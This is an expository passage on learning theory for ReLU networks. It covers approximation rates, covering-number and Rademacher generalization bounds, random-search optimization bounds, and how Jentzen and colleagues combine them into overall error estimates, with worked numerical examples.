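A network that can approximate squares can also approximate products, since xy = [(x + y)² − x² − y²]/2, and therefore polynomials. A smooth function is close to a polynomial on each small cell of a grid, and the smoother it is, the larger the cells can be. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) builds up to smooth functions in the same order. The exponent s/d still depends on the dimension d, so the curse of dimensionality disappears only if the smoothness s grows along with d.

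Shen and colleagues give a rate in terms of width W and depth L that improves on (WL)^(−2β/d) by a logarithmic factor, and they show that it is optimal in width and depth separately. A fully connected network has about W²L parameters. Widening the layers to multiply WL by 32 therefore multiplies the number of parameters by about 1,024, as in Yarotsky's rate for s = 1, while adding layers to do the same multiplies it by only 32.

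**Barron's rate** has an exponent that does not depend on the dimension. It applies to functions f whose high frequencies carry little weight, in the sense that the integral of ‖ω‖₂ · |f̂(ω)| over all frequencies ω is finite, where f̂ is the Fourier transform of f. Up to a constant, such a function is an average of infinitely many simple functions, each of which takes one hidden unit. If we draw m of these at random and average them, the expected squared distance from the full average is at most C²/m, as with any sample mean, where C bounds the size of the simple functions. At least one choice of m units must do as well as this expectation, so some network with m hidden units is within C/√m of f.

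This distance is the root-mean-square error, not the largest error at any input. The bound can still depend on the dimension d through C, which may grow quickly with d for a given family of targets. The condition is also restrictive, since a Lipschitz function of ten variables need not satisfy it. Targets with compositional structure can also avoid the curse of dimensionality.

### Why the constructed weights must stay small

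The combined theorems use the maximum construction even though these rates are much better. Jentzen and Riekert acknowledge that faster rates exist, but they chose the maximum because it is simple and because they needed clear control over the size of the parameters.

If the constructed network had weights as large as a million, c would have to be at least a million, and random restarts would have to draw their starting parameters from a much larger range.

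A large c is costly because it makes networks sensitive to small changes in their parameters. For inputs in [0,1]ᵈ and c ≥ 1, Beck and colleagues show that

|N_θ(x) − N_ϑ(x)| ≤ L(W + 1)^L c^(L−1) · (largest |θ_k − ϑ_k|).

Each layer can magnify a change made in the layers before it, which is why L appears in the exponents. For L = 7, W = 120 and c = 2, the factor in front is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, and raising c from 2 to 20 multiplies it by a million. This is a worst case, and most networks are far less sensitive, but the bounds on the generalization and optimization errors both rely on it, so a smaller depth is worth having.

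In the maximum construction, the weights are 0, ±1 or ±Λ, and the biases are, up to sign, coordinates of grid points, values of f or differences of two such values. All parameters are therefore at most max{2, Λ} in absolute value, however fine the grid is. Higher accuracy requires more units but not larger parameters, so c can stay fixed while the network grows.

Using a sharper rate in a combined theorem therefore requires knowing how large the weights in that construction become, and then redoing the generalization and optimization bounds for networks of that shape. Jiao and colleagues make the more general point that an approximation theorem is useful for a trained network only together with compatible statistical and optimization estimates. Norm-controlled approximation theorems meet this need by bounding both the approximation error and the weights, and the approximation results for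 parallel networks also limit the parameters.

The sensitivity bound also shows that no construction with limited weights can avoid the curse of dimensionality for all Lipschitz targets. We can divide the cube into qᵈ cells and, in each cell, add a tent of height Λ/(2q), pointing either up or down, to the constant function 1/2. This gives 2^(qᵈ) functions, all with Lipschitz constant Λ, and any two of them differ by Λ/q at the centre of some cell.

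Suppose that a network class can approximate each of these functions to within ε. Round the parameters of the approximating networks finely enough that no output moves by more than ε. As long as 4ε < Λ/q, two different functions must still have different rounded parameters. If each rounded parameter takes b bits, there are at most 2^(bD) possibilities, so

bD ≥ qᵈ.

For Λ = 2, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the largest allowed q is 49, and the class needs about 8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or more than 10¹⁴ parameters even at 250 bits per parameter. For ε = 0.1, q is only 4, and about a million bits are enough to satisfy the inequality. The sensitivity bound gives about 116 bits per parameter for L = 10, W = 1,000 and c = 2, so the minimum is roughly 9,000 parameters. A network with this depth and width has about 8 million. Exponential growth is therefore unavoidable as the required error shrinks, but this argument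 does not imply that an error of 0.1 in ten dimensions needs close to 10³⁰ units.

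## How far can the training error be from the true error?

To use the error inequality, we need a bound on G, the largest gap between the true risk R(θ) and the empirical risk Rₙ(θ) over the whole network class. For a single network chosen before the data are drawn, the gap is of order 1/√n. A covering argument extends this rate to the whole class, multiplied by a factor that grows with network size.

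### One network chosen in advance

Fix a parameter vector θ before drawing the samples, and let Zᵢ = (N_θ(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)² be the squared error on sample i. The Zᵢ are independent, each has mean R(θ), and Rₙ(θ) is their average. Squaring the gap and taking the expectation gives

E[(Rₙ(θ) − R(θ))²] = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(Zᵢ − R(θ))(Zⱼ − R(θ))] = Var(Z₁)/n.

For i ≠ j, independence makes the expectation zero, so only n of the n² terms remain. Since Z₁ lies between 0 and 1, Z₁² ≤ Z₁, so the variance of Z₁ is at most R(θ) − R(θ)² ≤ 1/4. The root mean square of the gap is therefore at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.1 for 25 samples and 0.01 for 2,500.

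Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded independent variables, gives the matching bound in probability:

P(|Rₙ(θ) − R(θ)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 265 samples, the gap is below 0.1 with probability at least 99%.

Neither result applies to the trained network, because θ̂ depends on all n samples, so its squared errors on them are not independent. The bound has to hold for every network in the class simultaneously.

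For N networks fixed in advance, the probability that at least one has a gap of ε or more is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), which is at most 2N exp(−2nε²). The required number of samples therefore grows only with ln N. A guarantee that requires 265 samples for one network requires 956 for a million networks. But parameters vary continuously, so a network class contains infinitely many networks, and the union bound does not apply directly.

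### The covering argument

Networks with nearly equal parameters have nearly equal outputs, so if the gap between training error and true error is small on a fine enough grid of parameter vectors, it is small everywhere. Beck and colleagues use this idea to bound G.

They start from the sensitivity bound of the previous section: if no parameter changes by more than r, the output changes by at most Mr, where

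M = L(W + 1)^L c^(L−1).

The proof follows the change through the layers. Inputs are at most 1, and each number in a layer is a weighted sum of at most W numbers plus a bias. The numbers leaving layer k are therefore at most m_k = ((W + 1)c)ᵏ in size. Let e_k be the largest change in any of them. The altered weights and biases of layer k contribute at most (W + 1)m_{k−1}r, and the layer magnifies earlier changes by at most Wc, so

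e_k ≤ (W + 1)m_{k−1}r + Wc · e_{k−1}.

ReLU and clipping never increase the difference between two numbers. Starting from e₀ = 0, this recursion produces L terms after L layers, each at most (W + 1)^L c^(L−1) r, which proves the bound.

A squared error changes by at most twice as much as the output, because

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)[(a − y) + (b − y)]

and both differences in the square bracket are at most 1 in size. So the true and empirical risks each change by at most 2Mr, and the gap between them by at most 4Mr.

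We cover the cube [−c, c]ᴰ of all parameter vectors with balls of radius r = ε/(8M). Distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, so each ball is a small cube, and at most (4c/r)ᴰ = (32Mc/ε)ᴰ balls are enough. Within a ball, the gap differs from the gap at the centre by at most ε/2. So if G is at least ε, the gap at one of the centres is at least ε/2.

The centres do not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality holds at each of them. The union bound then gives

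P(G ≥ ε) ≤ 2(32Mc/ε)ᴰ exp(−nε²/2).

For this probability to be at most δ, it is enough that

n ≥ (2/ε²) · [D ln(32Mc/ε) + ln(2/δ)].

M grows exponentially with depth, but the sample size depends only on its logarithm:

ln(32Mc/ε) = L ln((W + 1)c) + ln(32L/ε).

The exponential factor has become a term proportional to L.

For example, if L = 3, W = 10 and c = 2, with ten inputs and ten units in each of the two hidden layers, then D = 231 and M = 15,972. For ε = 0.1, the bound on the number of balls is about 10¹⁶¹⁹. Its natural logarithm is about 3,700, and about 750,000 samples are enough to keep G below 0.1 with 99% probability. Raising the probability to 99.9999% requires fewer than 2,000 more samples.

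Doubling L to 6 multiplies M by about 21,000, but ln(32Mc/ε) rises only from 16 to 26. The required sample size grows to about 2.9 million, and more of this increase comes from the number of parameters, now 561, than from the logarithm.

### Bounding the expected gap

Jentzen and Welti use the same kind of cover to bound the expected value of G, but they work with moments instead of probabilities. Let g₁, …, g_N be the gaps at the N centres. The p-th power of the largest gap is at most the sum of all the p-th powers, so

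(E[max gᵢᵖ])^(1/p) ≤ N^(1/p) · max (E[gᵢᵖ])^(1/p).

For p = 2 the factor N^(1/p) is √N, which is too large to be useful with 10¹⁶¹⁹ balls. A larger p reduces this factor but increases the other one, whose bound is 2√(p − 1)/√n. Choosing p = 2 ln N makes N^(1/p) equal to √e, about 1.65. The whole bound is then of order √(ln N/n), so it depends on N only through its logarithm, as the union bound does. This bound on a high moment also bounds the expected value, because E[G] ≤ (E[Gᵖ])^(1/p) for p ≥ 1.

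The radius of the balls shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so that the variation within a ball is of the same order as the gap at its centre. For inputs and outputs in [0,1], the result is

E[G] ≤ 9L(W + 1) · √ln(4n^(1/L)(W + 1)c) / √n ≤ 9L(W + 1)² ln(3nc) / √n.

For inputs between −b and b, with b ≥ 1, nb replaces n inside both logarithms. The theorem also extends the bounds to higher moments, (E[Gᵖ])^(1/p), with each logarithm replaced by the larger of p and that logarithm.

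For the example network and a million samples, the final form of the bound gives 3,267 · 15.6/1,000, or about 51. This gives no information, because both risks lie between 0 and 1 and so G cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 10¹² samples.

Most of this excess comes from the last simplification. It shortens the formula, but in the example it replaces the square root of the logarithm, which is 3.0, with 11 · 15.6 = 172. The longer formula gives 0.90 at a million samples and 0.1 at about 90 million.

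Jentzen and Riekert remove the factor 2 from the moment bound for a single network, and their final bound is 5L(W + 1)^(3/2) ln(4nc)/√n. The bound of Beck and colleagues also limits the expected gap, because G is at most 1 and so E[G] ≤ ε + P(G > ε). With ε = 0.099 and a probability of 0.001, about 763,000 samples guarantee an expected gap of at most 0.1.

| Bound on E[G] for L = 3, W = 10, c = 2 | Value at a million samples | Samples needed for 0.1 |
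|---|---|---|
| Jentzen and Welti, final form | 51 | 9 × 10¹¹ |
| Jentzen and Welti, longer form | 0.90 | 9 × 10⁷ |
| Jentzen and Riekert, final form | 8.7 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Jentzen and Riekert, longer form | 0.52 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Beck and colleagues, converted | 0.087 | 8 × 10⁵ |

In this example, the Hoeffding-based bound is the strongest, even for the expected value. The moment bounds are easier to use in a combined theorem, since one formula covers every moment and there is no ε to choose. All the bounds shrink like 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, so the differences come from constants and simplifications.

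With many training examples, it also makes little difference whether a theorem bounds the expected value of G or bounds G with high probability. Replacing one of the n examples changes G by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, one of the tools in the review by Jiao and colleagues, then implies that G exceeds its expected value by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For a million examples and δ = 1%, this margin is about 0.0015.

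Even the strongest of these bounds requires a lot of data. In the wave example, the constant network has an overall error of 1/32 without any training. To guarantee that the ten-unit network does better, 2G has to be below about 1/32, even if training finds the empirical risk minimizer. With c = 2, the Hoeffding-based bound requires about 3.7 million samples to guarantee this with 99% probability, although the network has only 31 parameters.

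### Does the bound avoid the curse of dimensionality?

Jentzen and Welti point out that the generalization term in their theorem does not suffer from the curse of dimensionality, which is true for a network of given size. The bound shrinks like 1/√n, up to a logarithm, for every input dimension d. The dimension affects the bound only through W, which includes the input layer and is therefore at least d. In the example, increasing the number of inputs from 10 to 100, with hidden layers as wide as the input, multiplies the final form of the bound by about 84.

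But the network cannot stay small if it also has to be close to an arbitrary Lipschitz target. The simplified approximation bound in the previous section required 57,600 units per hidden layer in two dimensions and 6 × 10³⁰ in ten. At these widths, the longer form of Jentzen and Riekert's bound requires about 3 × 10¹⁶ samples in two dimensions and nearly 10⁷¹ in ten for an expected gap of 0.1. The sample requirement is therefore also subject to the curse of dimensionality, because it depends on the width.

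### Rademacher complexity

A cover of the parameter cube takes no account of where the inputs lie. Two parameter vectors count as different even if their networks agree on every sample. Rademacher complexity, which Bartlett and Mendelson developed for statistical learning, instead measures a class of functions by its values on the samples. Jiao and colleagues define it as

Rad = E[ sup over g in the class of (1/n)(σ₁g(X₁) + … + σₙg(Xₙ)) ],

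where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of everything else, and the expectation is over these signs only. The signs are pure noise, so Rad measures how well the class can fit noise.

A class containing a single function has Rad = 0, because the signs average out. For the class of all constants between 0 and 1, the best constant is 1 if the signs sum to a positive number and 0 otherwise, which gives Rad ≈ 0.4/√n, or 0.04 for 100 samples. If the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the samples, the best function equals 1 where the sign is positive and 0 elsewhere, so Rad is 1/2 for every n.

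The link to the generalization error is an argument called symmetrization. Imagine a second, independent set of n samples. The true risk R(θ) is the expected empirical risk on this second set, so the expected value of the largest R(θ) − Rₙ(θ) is at most the expected largest difference between the empirical risks on the two sets. Exchanging the i-th samples of the two sets does not change their joint distribution. Each difference of squared errors can therefore carry a random sign, and separating the two sets gives

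E[largest R(θ) − Rₙ(θ)] ≤ 2E[Rad],

where the complexity is that of the squared errors as functions of (X, Y). For G, which also counts gaps in the other direction, the class has to include the negatives of these functions.

The squared error changes at most twice as fast as the network's output so, by a contraction inequality, the complexity of the squared errors is at most twice that of the networks.

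Calculating Rad for a network class still requires a bound on the supremum. For N functions with values between −1 and 1, Massart's lemma gives Rad ≤ √(2 ln N/n), and a cover again reduces an infinite class to a finite one. For the example at a million samples, Massart's lemma with a single cover of the parameter cube gives E[G] ≤ 0.19, compared with 0.087 from Hoeffding's inequality.

Dudley's chaining method combines covers at many scales. It approximates each function by a coarse centre, then by finer ones, and bounds the small differences between successive centres. This can remove logarithmic factors from the bound when n is large, but with the review's constants, the bound for the example is above 1.

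Rademacher complexity can reflect the inputs that actually occur, and it also works with measures of network size other than the number of parameters, such as weight norms. These are its advantages, rather than tighter bounds for small networks.

### Pseudo-dimension

Another way to build a cover is to count the patterns that a class can produce. The pseudo-dimension of a class is the largest v for which there are v inputs, each with its own threshold, where functions in the class can lie above or below the thresholds in all 2ᵛ combinations. Straight lines in one dimension have pseudo-dimension 2, because a line can pass above or below the thresholds at two inputs in any combination, but not at three. The pseudo-dimension extends the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which applies to functions with only two possible outputs.

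For ReLU networks with a fixed architecture, Jiao and colleagues cite the bound

v ≤ C · D · L · ln(eD),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the network. The proof relies on the fact that, once it is settled which units are active on the given inputs, the output is a polynomial in the parameters. A limited number of polynomials can produce only a limited number of sign patterns.

The pseudo-dimension v in turn limits the size of a cover. If outputs lie in [0,1] and n ≥ v, then for any n inputs, (4en/(εv))ᵛ functions are enough to approximate every network in the class to within ε on those inputs. Here v takes the place of the number of parameters, and Massart's lemma gives a bound on E[G] of order √(v/n), up to logarithmic factors.

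This calculation does not involve the parameter bound c. If the weights are unrestricted, the parameter cube is infinite and no finite number of balls can cover it, but the pseudo-dimension is still finite. Finite bounds on the pseudo-dimension also exist for networks with smooth activations such as tanh, but the analyses in the review use a covering of the parameter cube instead.

For bounded weights, both covers give a bound on E[G] of roughly LW/√n times logarithmic factors, because D is at most about LW² and so √(DL) is at most about LW. Rates faster than 1/√n require an additional condition on the variance of the squared errors. Once D is much larger than n, bounds based on counting parameters exceed 1, so a useful guarantee requires limiting something else, such as the norms of the weights.

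## How close can random restarts come to the best parameters?

The optimization error, Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(v), is the only part of the error inequality we have not yet bounded. Gradient descent is hard to analyze because the empirical risk is not convex in the parameters, so the first complete theorems use a much cruder procedure. It draws K parameter vectors θ₁, …, θ_K independently and uniformly from the cube [−c, c]ᴰ and keeps the one with the lowest empirical risk. Beck and colleagues call this the minimum Monte Carlo method. In optimization it is usually called pure random search, as in the survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019).

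With enough draws, one of them should land close to the comparison vector v, and networks with similar parameters have similar empirical risks. The proof shows how many draws are enough.

### The chance that a draw lands near v

A draw is within δ of v if each of its D coordinates is within δ of the matching coordinate of v. Along one axis, which has length 2c, the suitable values fill an interval of length 2δ, or of length δ if v lies on the edge of the cube. The coordinates are independent, so for δ ≤ 2c

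P(one draw lands within δ of v) ≥ (δ/2c)ᴰ.

With c = 2 and δ = 0.4, the right-hand side is one in ten for a single parameter and one in ten billion for ten parameters.

The draws are independent too, so the chance that all K of them miss is at most

(1 − (δ/2c)ᴰ)ᴷ ≤ exp(−K(δ/2c)ᴰ).

This becomes small only once K is well above (2c/δ)ᴰ.

### From distance to empirical risk

Changing every parameter by at most δ changes the empirical risk by at most 2Mδ, where M = L(W + 1)^L c^(L−1) is the sensitivity factor from the covering argument. Let Δ be the distance from v to the nearest draw. Then the lowest empirical risk among the draws exceeds Rₙ(v) by at most 2MΔ.

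The expected value of Δ is the integral of the probability that Δ exceeds δ, which is the probability that all draws miss:

E[Δ] ≤ ∫₀^∞ exp(−K(δ/2c)ᴰ) dδ = 2c · Γ(1 + 1/D)/K^(1/D) ≤ 2c/K^(1/D).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which is at most 1 between 1 and 2. Multiplying by 2M gives the bound on the expected shortfall:

E[min over k of Rₙ(θ_k) − Rₙ(v)] ≤ 4Mc/K^(1/D) = 4L(W + 1)^L c^L / K^(1/D).

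Jentzen and Welti reach the same bound by a slightly longer route. They then replace D in the exponent by L(W + 1)², which is at least as large because each of the L layers has at most W(W + 1) parameters. The new exponent, 1/(L(W + 1)²), weakens the bound but depends only on the depth and width. Higher moments also satisfy the earlier bound. For every p up to D, the p-th root of the expected p-th power of the shortfall is at most 4Mc/K^(1/D).

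*Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (Jentzen, Kuckuck and von Wurstemberger, 2023) gives the same derivation in textbook form. It also proves a sharper sensitivity bound, which replaces (W + 1)^L with the product of (layer size + 1) over all layers before the output. For the wave network, with one input and ten hidden units, this reduces the factor from 121 to 2 · 11 = 22. The sharper bound improves the constant but doesn't change the exponent.

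Beck and colleagues state the result as a bound in probability. For ε ≤ 4Mc,

P(min over k of Rₙ(θ_k) − Rₙ(v) > ε) ≤ exp(−K(ε/4Mc)ᴰ).

Improving accuracy takes many more restarts than improving reliability. Doubling K lowers the bound on the failure probability from 1% to 0.01%, whereas halving ε multiplies the required K by 2ᴰ.

The argument works for any vector v in the cube that does not depend on the draws, even if N_v is far from the target. If the draws are independent of the training data, v can be the empirical risk minimizer, so random search eventually comes as close as desired to the lowest empirical risk in the class.

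### What the rate costs

In the previous section's example, L = 3, W = 10 and c = 2, so L(W + 1)² = 363, and halving Jentzen and Welti's bound takes 2³⁶³, or about 10¹⁰⁹, times as many restarts. With ten inputs and ten units in each hidden layer, the network has only 231 parameters, and using that number in the exponent reduces the factor to about 3 × 10⁶⁹.

The bound also starts very high. For a single draw it is 4Mc = 127,776, although an empirical risk never exceeds 1.

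| Network, with c = 2 | Exponent of K | Factor in K that halves the bound | K needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave network, L = 2, W = 10 | −1/31 | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁴² |
| L = 3, W = 10, exact parameter count | −1/231 | 3 × 10⁶⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁴¹⁰ |
| L = 3, W = 10, Jentzen and Welti's exponent | −1/363 | 2 × 10¹⁰⁹ | 4 × 10²²¹⁶ |

A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ parameter vectors per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶. For the 231-parameter network, 10³⁶ draws lower the bound from 127,776 to about 89,000.

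This happens because random points in a high-dimensional cube are almost never close to a given point. If v is at the centre of the cube, no coordinate of a draw can be more than 2 away from it. Yet among a million draws of 231 parameters, even the closest typically has some coordinate that is off by about 1.88.

Classical estimates of random search's speed apply as the number of draws goes to infinity. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) shows that in ten or more dimensions, actual convergence is much slower when the number of draws is far below 2ᴰ. The bound derived above holds for every K, so it still applies there, but with fewer than 2ᴰ draws it is above 2Mc, which is 63,888 in the example.

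### How pessimistic is the bound?

The derivation counts a draw as a success only if it lands near v. In fact, any vector with a low enough empirical risk will do. Let q be the share of the cube in which the empirical risk is at most Rₙ(v) + ε. The chance that at least one of K draws succeeds is then exactly

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ,

a special case of a formula in the survey of derivative-free methods. If q is small, about 4.6/q draws give a 99% chance of success. All the proof establishes about q is that it is at least (ε/4Mc)ᴰ, and the true value may be far larger.

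Part of the difference comes from symmetry. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. With two hidden layers of ten units, v can have (10!)², or about 10¹³, equivalent copies in the cube. Counting all of them would lower the 4 × 10¹⁴¹⁰ restarts in the table to about 3 × 10¹³⁹⁷ at best. In a ReLU network, one can also double the weights and bias that feed a hidden unit and halve the weights that leave it, so each hidden unit adds a direction in which v can move without changing the function. With 20 hidden units, this could improve the exponent from 1/231 to about 1/211, but random search would still be hopeless.

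For some functions, the dimension in the exponent is unavoidable. *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (Meunier, Legheraba and colleagues, 2021) studies random search on smooth functions with a single minimum, around which the function curves upwards in every direction. It proves matching upper and lower bounds of order K^(−2/D) on the expected shortfall. The exponent contains a 2 because such a function rises with the square of the distance from its minimum, so points near the minimum have a smaller shortfall than the Lipschitz bound allows. Halving the shortfall then takes 2^(D/2) times as many draws, or about 6 × 10³⁴ for 231 parameters. The empirical risk of a ReLU network has kinks and many equivalent minima, so the lower bound does not carry over directly, but it makes a dimension-free rate for random search seem unlikely without some special structure.

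Experiments can estimate the success probability directly. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses Guess and Check, which draws whole networks at random and keeps only those that classify every training example correctly. The natural baseline is a function that assigns one of two labels at random to each example, which fits n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ. For 32 examples, this is about one in four billion, regardless of the network's size. Random networks can do worse than this baseline on small samples because they tend to predict the same label everywhere. In the same experiments, stochastic gradient descent fitted the training data from almost every starting point.

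Parameters found by random sampling may have a different overall error from parameters found by training, even when their empirical risk is equally low. Earlier experiments comparing the two seemed to disagree, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace the disagreement to the amount of training data. In networks with binary weights, they find that gradient-based training generalizes better than random sampling, but that its advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. They estimate how common networks with given training and test accuracies are, so they do not have to sample networks at random until one fits the training data.

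### Why gradient steps play no part

In Jentzen and Welti's procedure, the K random vectors are only the starting points for gradient descent. The bound for random search still applies, because the starting vectors remain among the candidates for the final selection. Adding candidates can only lower a minimum:

min over all checked vectors of Rₙ ≤ min over the K starting vectors of Rₙ.

For instance, suppose three runs for the wave start at empirical risks of 0.31, 0.14 and 0.09 and end at 0.058, 0.071 and 0.055. The procedure selects the network with 0.055. The comparison network has an empirical risk of 0.0625, so the actual optimization error is −0.0075. The proof uses only the best start, 0.09, so its optimization error is 0.0275. If all three runs had ended at 0.5, the procedure would have returned the initial network with 0.09, or a better one found during training, and the proof would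 be the same.

The theorem therefore assumes very little about the gradient steps. The step size can be any real number. A step size of zero leaves the parameters where they started, and a negative one moves them uphill. The samples used to compute the gradients need not be independent, so the theorem covers both stochastic and ordinary gradient descent. Only the n samples used for the final selection must be independent draws from the true distribution. If a step takes the parameters outside the cube that the generalization bound covers, the procedure ignores the resulting parameter vector. Jentzen and Welti's more general result replaces gradient descent with an arbitrary sequence of random vectors after each start.

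The theorem therefore gives a guarantee for random search, which also covers training because the starting points remain candidates for the final parameters. For a single training run, K = 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. In the example, the bound on the optimization error is 127,776 whether the run takes no steps or a billion. Jentzen and Riekert, who use the same optimization bound, describe finding a rate in the number of gradient steps as one of the most challenging problems and do not attempt it. Such a rate would require a proof that gradient descent itself lowers the empirical risk far enough, which it may not do from a random start.

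## How do the three bounds combine into one overall estimate?

The previous three sections each bounded one term of the error inequality,

‖N_θ̂ − f‖² ≤ ‖N_v − f‖² + 2G + [Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(v)].

Three papers, all co-written by Arnulf Jentzen, combine the three bounds into one overall estimate. Beck and colleagues bound the probability of a large error when training is pure random search. Jentzen and Welti bound the expected error and allow training by gradient descent. Jentzen and Riekert then show that far fewer layers are enough.

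All three papers use essentially the setting of the earlier sections, with K starting vectors drawn uniformly from the cube [−c, c]ᴰ, where c is at least 2 and at least the target's Lipschitz constant Λ. The papers allow other bounded ranges for inputs and outputs, but here both lie in [0,1].

### The probability of a large error under random search

The theorem of Beck and colleagues starts from a tolerance ε ≤ 1 for the root of the overall error. The network must have room for the maximum construction on a grid of Q ≥ 2 points, fine enough that every input is within ε/(4Λ) of a grid point. This takes at least Q + 1 layers of weights. The first hidden layer needs 2dQ units, and hidden layer i needs 2Q − 2i + 3 units for i from 2 to Q. For such a network,

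P(‖N_θ̂ − f‖ > ε) ≤ exp(−K(ε²/(16Mc²))ᴰ) + 2(128Mc²/ε²)ᴰ exp(−nε⁴/32),

where M = L(W + 1)^L c^(L−1) is the sensitivity factor from the covering argument. (The earlier bounds had c in place of c². The extra factor is there because the theorem allows inputs as large as c.)

The first term bounds the chance that random search fails, and the second bounds the chance that G is large. The approximation error has no separate term because the size requirement already controls it.

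The proof divides the allowance ε² into quarters. The constructed network stays within 2Λ · ε/(4Λ) = ε/2 of f, so its squared distance uses up one quarter. If the optimization error and G are each at most ε²/4, the inequality gives

ε²/4 + 2 · ε²/4 + ε²/4 = ε².

The overall error can therefore exceed ε² only if the optimization error or G exceeds ε²/4, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the two probabilities. The proof takes v to be the network in the class with the lowest true risk. It uses the constructed network only to show that v is close enough to f.

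For example, with one input, Λ = 2, c = 2 and ε = 0.29, fourteen grid points are enough, so L = 15 and the hidden layers have 28, 27, 25, 23, … and finally 3 units. The network has 4,271 parameters. With 1.4 billion samples and about 10^(129,000) restarts, each term on the right is at most 0.005. The conversion lemma from the first section then bounds the expected root of the overall error by 0.29 + 0.01 = 0.30. The comparison with the other theorems uses the same target of 0.30.

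The bound depends on the number of samples n through nε⁴, so halving ε for a fixed network takes 16 times as many samples. G has to be below ε²/4, and the number of samples Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the inverse square of the allowed gap.

### The expected error, with gradient descent allowed

Jentzen and Welti add gradient descent from each of the K starting vectors before the final selection. They can check the empirical risk at only some of the steps, as long as these include the starting vectors. The gradients can come from separate mini-batches, in which case n includes only the samples reserved for checking the risk.

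They describe the uniform starting distribution as in accordance with Xavier initialization, a common way to choose starting weights. But Xavier initialization uses a narrower range for wider layers, about ±0.16 between two layers of 120 units, while in the theorem the range is always at least ±2.

Their bound on the expected L1 distance is

E|N_θ̂(X) − f(X)| ≤ dc³/min{L, sizes of the hidden layers}^(1/d)
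+ c³L(W + 1) ln(en)/n^(1/4)
+ L(W + 1)^L c^(L+1)/K^(1/(2L(W+1)²)).

The expectation is over the training data, the random starts and a new input X. The three terms bound the contributions of the approximation, generalization and optimization errors, in that order. In the second term, e is Euler's number, so ln(en) = 1 + ln n. The number of gradient steps T does not appear in the bound, for the reason given in the previous section.

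Jentzen and Welti claim to give the first strong error analysis, a claim qualified in the first section, and the first full error analysis for stochastic gradient descent with random initialization.

### From three bounds to one

The derivation starts from the loosened form of the error inequality. Let Z = ‖N_θ̂ − f‖² be the overall error, which is random because θ̂ is. Let a be the largest distance between N_v and f at any input, and let O be the smallest value of |Rₙ(θ_k) − Rₙ(v)| over the K starting vectors. Then, in every run,

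Z ≤ a² + 2G + O.

To bound the p-th moment of Z, Jentzen and Welti use Minkowski's inequality. For random variables U, V ≥ 0 and p ≥ 1,

(E[(U + V)ᵖ])^(1/p) ≤ (E[Uᵖ])^(1/p) + (E[Vᵖ])^(1/p).

This is a triangle inequality for random variables, and it does not require U and V to be independent. That is essential here, because G and O depend on the same training samples. Since a is not random,

(E[Zᵖ])^(1/p) ≤ a² + 2(E[Gᵖ])^(1/p) + (E[Oᵖ])^(1/p).

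For p < 1, Jensen's inequality shows that the left side is at most E[Z], so the case p = 1 covers it.

Now each term can be replaced with its bound from the previous sections. With A = min{L, sizes of the hidden layers}, the result is

(E[Zᵖ])^(1/p) ≤ 9d²Λ²/A^(2/d)
+ 18L(W + 1)² max{p, ln(3nc²)}/√n
+ 4L(W + 1)^L c^(L+1) max{p, 1}/K^(1/(L(W+1)²)).

This is the strong bound in its squared form, and the generalization term falls like 1/√n up to a logarithm.

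The higher moments are useful because they limit how often a run goes badly wrong. With c = 2 and a million samples or more, ln(3nc²) is at least 16.3, so the generalization term is the same for every p up to 16. Suppose that the network is large enough, and n and K are then large enough, for the whole right side to be at most 0.01 at p = 16. Markov's inequality, applied to Z¹⁶, then gives

P(Z > 0.02) ≤ (0.01/0.02)¹⁶ = 1/65,536.

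The expected value alone would only show that this probability is at most 1/2.

The general theorem also covers gradient descent that moves through a larger cube, [−B, B]ᴰ with B ≥ c, while the starting vectors still come from [−c, c]ᴰ. In the bound above, this changes only the logarithm, which becomes ln(3nBc). Raising B from c to 1000c adds about 6.9 to the logarithm.

### Why 1/√n becomes 1/n^(1/4)

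The theorem for the L1 distance follows by taking square roots. For p = 1/2, the left side of the squared bound is (E[√Z])². If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the three terms on the right, then

E[√Z] ≤ √(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) ≤ √t₁ + √t₂ + √t₃.

Taking the square root changes 1/√n to 1/n^(1/4) and A^(2/d) to A^(1/d), and it halves the exponent of K. By Jensen's inequality, the L1 distance is at most √Z for any network, so the bound on E[√Z] also holds for the expected L1 distance. A few simplifications then give the form stated above.

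If the bound on the squared error is 0.01, the bound on its root is 0.1, and both require the same n. The exponent 1/4 therefore does not mean that the network learns more slowly. When two papers report different powers of n, it helps to check first whether their bounds use the same distance.

Taking the three roots separately makes the bound looser, though. If each root is 0.1, their sum is 0.3, but √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) is about 0.17.

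### Exponentially fewer layers

Jentzen and Riekert keep the procedure and the optimization bound but compute the maximum in pairs. Their theorem states that

E|N_θ̂(X) − f(X)| ≤ 6dc/min{2^L, sizes of the hidden layers}^(1/d)
+ L(W + 1)^L c^(L+1)/K^(1/(2L(W+1)²))
+ 4cL(W + 1) ln(en)/n^(1/4).

The first term bounds the distance between the comparison network and the target. It shrinks as the hidden layers widen, if L grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the width. In the theorem of Jentzen and Welti, L had to grow as fast as the width itself. The second term, for optimization, is identical to theirs. The third, for generalization, has 4c in place of c³.

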